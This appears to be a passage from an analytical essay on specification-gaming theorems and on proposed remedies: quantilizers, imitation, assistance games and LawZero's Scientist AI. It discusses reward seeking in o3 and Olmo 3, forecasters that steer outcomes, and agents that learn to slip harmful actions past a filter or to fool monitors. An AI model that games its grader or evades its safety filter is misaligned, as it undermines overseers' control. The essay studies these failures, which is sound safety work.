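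The prediction also depends on many more assumptions. The general strategy has to occur at least occasionally from the start and work as well as each habit does. Most importantly, what the system learns in one environment has to carry over to the others. If a designer used evolutionary search to build a separate program for each environment, the general strategy would gain nothing from the other environments and would stay at a millionth of the weight of each habit, however many environments there were. To apply the prediction to a successor paradigm, a forecaster would have to know how systems built under it share what they learn between tasks.

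When a theory makes sharper predictions, cases can also count against it. Højmark and colleagues had found that later versions of o3, from a run without safety training, sided more with their grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried to replicate this on Olmo 3 and didn't find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open language model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards.

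The Olmo result is evidence against the simple claim that reinforcement learning turns language models into reward seekers. It is weaker evidence against the prediction about varied training, because Olmo's training may not have been varied enough, or reward-seeking reasoning may have been too rare at the start for training to strengthen it. Testing these explanations would require measuring how varied the training was and how common such reasoning was at the start, in both Olmo and a model that does show the effect.

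## Which premises a successor paradigm could break

A new kind of AI can escape a theorem only by breaking a premise that the theorem needs. The table covers seven premises, and "Yes" means that the theorem needs the premise. Some theorems also need premises that are not in the table, such as the independent rewards in the result about information.

| Theorem | Fixed proxy | Omitted attributes compete for resources | Rich policy set | Pressure taken to the limit | Heavy-tailed error | Objective over outcomes | Something pursues the proxy | Strongest conclusion |
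|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell on neglected attributes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Severe loss, if the attributes can fall low enough |
| Wang and Huang on unmeasured quality | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Shortfall |
| Skalse and colleagues on reward functions | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | Misordering |
| *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* on learned models | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | Misordering |
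| Karwowski and colleagues on rising pressure | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | A fall from a peak is possible |
| Kwa and colleagues on tails | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Shortfall |
| Marklund and colleagues on information | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Severe loss, on average |

The two misordering theorems don't depend on the proxy staying fixed, because they apply again to whatever replaces it. They are very hard to avoid, but they also predict the least. The two theorems that predict severe loss both assume a fixed objective over outcomes and an optimizer that pursues it to the limit, which gives designers several ways to avoid the result. Four proposals attempt this, and each faces the objection that a proxy will return somewhere else in the system.

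### Quantilizers

Maximizing a proxy means taking the highest-scoring action, however strange it is. In 2016 Jessica Taylor of MIRI, an AI safety research institute, proposed a milder rule called a **quantilizer**. It starts from a base distribution D over actions, such as how likely a competent person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by proxy score, keeps the top fraction q (measured by probability under D), and picks one of those at random in proportion to D. With q = 0.1, it acts as that person would in the highest-scoring tenth of cases.

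Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the key step in the proof that this limits harm:

1. The actions that the quantilizer keeps have a total probability of q under D. To make their probabilities add up to 1, it divides each by q. It never takes the others. So for every action a, its probability Q(a) is at most D(a)/q.
2. Let h(a) be the harm that action a does, which is never below zero. The quantilizer's expected harm is Σ Q(a)h(a), which is at most (1/q) × Σ D(a)h(a).
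3. The last sum is the expected harm of the base distribution. The quantilizer therefore does at most 1/q times as much harm as the person it starts from.

If the base harm is 0.01 and q is 0.1, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 0.1, however bad the proxy is. In the worst case, one in a hundred of the person's actions causes a harm of 1, and the proxy ranks all of those actions in the top tenth. The quantilizer then picks a harmful action one time in ten, while a maximizer might pick one every time.

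A quantilizer also lacks the loophole that Kwa and colleagues found in KL penalties. In the earlier example, a model could raise the probability of an extreme exploit from one in 10¹⁵ to one in 10,000 with almost no penalty. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 could raise it only to one in 10¹⁴.

Best-of-n sampling already works in roughly this way. The chance of selecting a given answer is at most n times the chance of writing it once, so the best of ten answers has the same tenfold limit. A commenter on *Explained Simply* calls best-of-n simpler and almost as good. The commenter thinks the important part of Taylor's work is a second theorem, which shows that no rule offers a better guarantee than Taylor's if designers know only that the base distribution does limited harm on average. A rule that favoured some action more strongly might favour the one that does all the harm.

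The guarantee is weak when good outcomes are rare in the base distribution. Suppose people would find a cure for some disease once in a billion attempts. To find it reliably, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a billion, and the limit on harm is then a billion times the base harm. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the proposal, also warns that quantilizers depend strongly on the base distribution and do badly in repeated games. Suppose a disaster takes ten steps in a row, and people take each one with probability 0.01. A system that quantilizes every step separately could take each with probability 0.1, which makes the whole sequence ten billion times as likely. Quantilizing whole plans reduces that factor to ten, but the system then does only as well as the best tenth of people's plans.

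Whether that is worth having depends on how much better the top tenth of actions is than the average. Suppose people's actions score 1 on average and do 0.1 of harm that the proxy misses, so copying them guarantees a value of 0.9. If the top tenth averages 5, a quantilizer guarantees 5 − 1 = 4. If it averages 1.5, the guarantee is only 0.5, and copying is safer. *When to use quantilization* reaches much the same rule.

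The bound also assumes that the proxy misses only harms. Carey shows that if it can also miss unlimited benefits, only exact imitation keeps a guarantee. For example, half of people's actions might cause a hidden harm of 100 and the other half a hidden benefit of 100, so that the average is zero. If the harmful half has the higher proxy scores, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 picks only from that half and causes a harm of 100 every time.

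Carey's experiments gave mixed results. In three simulated tasks, reinforcement learning on a faulty proxy produced gaming. For example, a one-legged robot that earned points for leaning forward fell over. The quantilizers, networks trained on the highest-scoring human demonstrations, beat those agents on the true objective in all three tasks. But they clearly beat plain imitation in only one task and did somewhat worse in the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task in which the guarantee applied. The abstract's statement that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" therefore overstates the results.

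Proxy maximization could return if the quantilizer hands its task to a maximizer, which is often an effective way to get a good score. MIRI replies that people rarely do this, so the base distribution makes it improbable. That reply is weaker if those people routinely delegate work to AI agents. An outer search, in which a user runs the quantilizer many times and keeps the highest-scoring result, is harder to answer. With q = 0.1, a thousand runs raise the limit on harm from 10 times the base harm to 10,000 times. No theorem about the quantilizer can rule this out, so someone has to control how people use it.

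### Imitation

Imitation learning has no objective over outcomes. Training compares the system's action with what a person did in the same situation and gives no extra credit for a better result. An exact copy does as much harm on average as the people it copies.

It also achieves only what they can, so it lacks the main attraction of rewarding outcomes. A faithful copy of a person isn't necessarily safe either. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, worry about systems that copy ordinary human self-preservation and moral flaws but run as many parallel instances and communicate much faster than people.

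The training loss, which measures how far the system's actions differ from the recorded ones, is a proxy, but a less worrying one than most because the system scores well by behaving like the demonstrators. A system with a low average loss can still behave badly in situations that the recordings barely cover, though that would be an ordinary error, not one that optimization encourages. The recordings are a bigger concern, because if the demonstrators were working for a bonus and neglecting whatever didn't count towards it, the system will learn to do the same.

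Developers also choose among finished imitators, perhaps by benchmark score, which brings back some optimization pressure, but not much. The chosen system's expected harm is at most the number of candidates times their average harm, so choosing among 20 candidates raises expected harm by a factor of at most 20.

The serious objection is that developers rarely stop at imitation. They first train today's language models to predict human text, without an objective over outcomes. They then use reinforcement learning to make the models more useful, which can bring such an objective back. Developers of an imitative successor would be tempted to do the same.

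### Assistance games

An **assistance game** has no fixed proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the idea in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person and a machine both try to satisfy the person's preferences, but only the person knows them. The machine keeps a range of hypotheses about those preferences and updates the hypotheses as it watches the person act.

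Uncertainty gives such a machine a reason to accept correction. Suppose the cleaning robot is considering throwing out the old furniture in the attic. It thinks there is a 60% chance its owner would be pleased, which is worth 4, and a 40% chance the owner would be upset, which is worth −4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8. If the robot asks first and the owner answers correctly, the bad case never happens, and the expected value is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4.

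The advantage of asking shrinks as the robot grows more confident that the owner would be pleased. At 99.9% confidence, asking is worth only 0.004 more than acting, so even a slight downside to interrupting the owner outweighs the gain. In the original case, the robot also expects to do better by not asking if it believes that the owner gives the wrong answer more than 40% of the time.

In this design, the robot's assumptions about people can become the new proxy. If none of its hypotheses includes sentimental value, more evidence will make it confident in a wrong one, which it will then optimize as firmly as any other fixed proxy. The usual remedy, which helps, is to include a very wide range of hypotheses and never let any of their probabilities fall to zero. But the designer also has to specify how behaviour reveals preferences, and people often act against their own wishes. If the robot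 reads every late-night snack as a considered choice, a wider range of hypotheses won't correct that mistake.

Giving feedback also takes time, and people may not understand the plans they are judging. Revision works only if it comes early enough, as with updated proxies in the resource model.

### Prediction without goals

**Scientist AI**, which Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, is meant to explain the world and answer questions about it without pursuing any outcome. Yoshua Bengio, who won a Turing Award for work on deep learning, founded the nonprofit LawZero to build it. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues at LawZero divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the ways a system can act on the world. They hope to keep the intelligence while limiting the other two.

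Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe the current design:

1. Software turns most of the training text into records of who said what. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), the data would record that a company called its product safe on a certain date, while the product's actual safety would remain an open question.
2. A neural network called the Predictor learns to estimate how likely a statement is to be true, given those records and some prior assumptions. If many people say the Earth is flat, the best explanation is that they share a false belief.
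3. Training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after it releases a prediction. Developers also can't choose between versions by how their released predictions turned out.
4. In use, separate code asks the Predictor how likely an answer or action is to cause harm, and blocks it if the estimate is too high.

The third step matters because accuracy alone doesn't prevent steering. In one of the paper's examples, a number goes up or down by one each round, and the published forecast influences which. Any forecast between 25% and 75% for "up" makes itself correct, so if the forecast gives "up" a 70% chance, "up" has a 70% chance. A perfectly accurate forecaster could therefore push the number towards any value. A forecaster that met the paper's condition would have to treat the two directions alike, so it couldn't push the number towards +5 from both sides. It could still push it towards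 0, as acknowledged in the paper, because swapping up and down leaves 0 unchanged.

The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training loss, before training favours some over others. C is the most that training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards harm, but it measures neither. If an outcome takes 50 false safety judgements and each has an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 50 is one in 10¹⁰⁰. But if one Predictor in 10,000 has a single flaw that causes all 50, the chance is one in 10,000.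 The paper argues in response that even a hidden goal would have to show up as a rare pattern of errors, which is plausible but needs testing.

The Predictor's training loss is also a proxy, and training optimizes it hard. Bengio and colleagues reply that the loss is lowest when the Predictor gives the honest answer, meaning the probability that follows from the data and the prior, so more optimization should make it more honest. The 2025 paper even claims that Scientist AI gets safer with more computing power. I think the reply is mostly sound for a loss that has this property, but an honest answer can still be wrong. If the data contain too little about some hazard, the Predictor will underestimate it even when it answers honestly.

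A commercial developer will find it hard to follow the rule about choosing between versions. Dropping a version because customers disliked its forecasts selects versions by the consequences of their forecasts, even if nobody changes the training code.

Critics also doubt that predicting and acting are as distinct as the 2025 paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, Raymond D pointed out that anyone could train a system to classify chess moves by quality, and that calling its outputs "moves" instead of "classifications" would make it a chess player. Another commenter replied that agency is a matter of degree and depends on training, ranging from a system trained for years on a company's share price to one whose training signal depends only on its answers. An agent adjusts its outputs to how people respond so that it gets the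 same result, while a predictor gives the same answer whatever people plan to do with it. Raymond D agreed that there is a spectrum and called the direction promising, but expected the safeguards to fail at superhuman capability.

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises the related worry that the system, if asked how to cure cancer, might describe steps that include building an agent to do it. The proposed safeguard is to estimate the harm of releasing the answer and withhold it if necessary.

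That check is less reliable when someone adds an outer search. Suppose a program proposes a million plans, of which 10,000 are dangerous, and the Predictor recognizes 99.9% of the dangerous ones, so ten get through. If the Predictor also overrates those ten, a program that picks the plan with the highest predicted success may well choose one of them, much as planners exploit learned world models. The safety argument relies on coordinated mistakes being unlikely to arise by chance, but a search can find separate mistakes and combine them. An auditor can still see how many plans the search tries and limit the number, because the search is in ordinary code.

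LawZero intends to build a version of this loop. In an April 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Bengio said the next step after a guardrail is an agent that uses the Predictor to estimate how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. He expects the same kind of guarantee to carry over. The July 2026 paper does not cover the safety of such agents, deliberate misuse or honest mistakes, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agents as current research. Using one model as both agent and guardrail is meant to stop the agent from learning to fool a separate monitor, but a single mistake could then make a plan look both effective and safe.

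The system is still being built, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, from November 2026. The 2026 paper specifies what the software that labels the training text must do, but doesn't supply a finished algorithm. LawZero plans to train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary ones. It also plans to adapt existing open models, which would be quicker but would lose the mathematical guarantees. By April it had raised about $35 million, while a full-scale model would cost billions.

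### Whether competition keeps the premises true

Even if these designs work, developers may not want them. Buyers pay for results, and rewarding outcomes and optimizing hard are good ways to get them, so competition could keep favouring systems for which the premises hold. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that the pressure to automate work is "irresistible", and told Wiblin that companies were too absorbed in keeping up with one another to try a different approach. Wiblin doubted that Scientist AI would be more capable, because if it were, companies would presumably be investing in it. Bengio answered that companies didn't yet understand the idea, partly because the mathematics was still unpublished.

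This argument is strong for two premises, objectives over outcomes and optimization pressure, but weaker for the others. No company gains from a fixed proxy, and a company that notices gaming early and revises its proxy will have a better product. Customers also dislike the gaming they can see, though competition does much less to reduce gaming they can't detect. Two of the leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, did best in Gray Swan's tests, so commercial success evidently doesn't require a high rate of cheating.

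A safer method could also lose its advantage if it is inefficient. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion noted that agency is useful, so less agentic training may need more computing power to reach the same ability, and the extra computing power may itself make agency more likely. The commenter knew of no way to calculate the net effect without experiments.

Scientist AI may be easier to sell as a filter for other companies' agents. *AI Safety* describes a predictor that supervises an agent and forecasts the consequences of actions such as installing a software patch. Companies would give up much less with this arrangement, but the agent still pursues outcomes, so the theorems still apply to it. If developers then penalize the agent in training whenever the filter blocks it, the filter's output becomes part of the proxy, and the agent can learn to propose harmful actions that the filter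 wrongly allows.

### Premises that already vary

Some of the seven premises hold in only some of today's systems, so researchers can study what happens without them. Reliably breaking others would require a new design.

| Premise | What varies today | What would take a new design |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure taken to the limit | Number of samples, penalties for leaving a base model, early stopping | Nothing, though a firm limit would have to cover outer searches too |
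| Heavy-tailed error | Tails differ between kinds of text and can grow heavier during training | A guarantee about tails in new situations |
| Fixed proxy | Developers revise proxies between versions | A system that stays uncertain about its objective while it acts |
| Objective over outcomes | Early training copies text, and later training often rewards results | Keeping outcomes out of training and out of the choice between versions |
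| Something pursues the proxy | Later versions of o3 sided more with their grader, while a test on Olmo 3 found no such effect | A reason to expect no pursuit even in very capable systems |
| Rich policy set | Systems that choose from a short list have few options, while those that write text or code have a vast number | A general-purpose system limited to actions that people have checked |
| Omitted attributes compete for resources | Depends on the task | Mostly outside the designer's control |

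Pressure is the easiest premise to study, and existing methods already come with some guarantees. Liu and colleagues slightly improve on Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee for policies that stay near a base policy, raising the guaranteed true gain in the earlier example from 0.125 to 0.14. The guarantee could also hold for a successor that kept the same kind of penalty, provided its designers could still measure the correlation and the distance from familiar behaviour.

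Failing to find reward-seeking in today's systems is weaker evidence than finding it. A language model that shows no sign of seeking reward may be too weak to do so, or may not have had the kind of training that produces it. Bengio and colleagues' argument concerns a Predictor whose entire training leaves out consequences, and no frontier model has been trained that way. LawZero's planned comparison of small models could show whether the method makes them more honest, but a small model may be unable to carry out the long, coordinated deception that the theorem is about.
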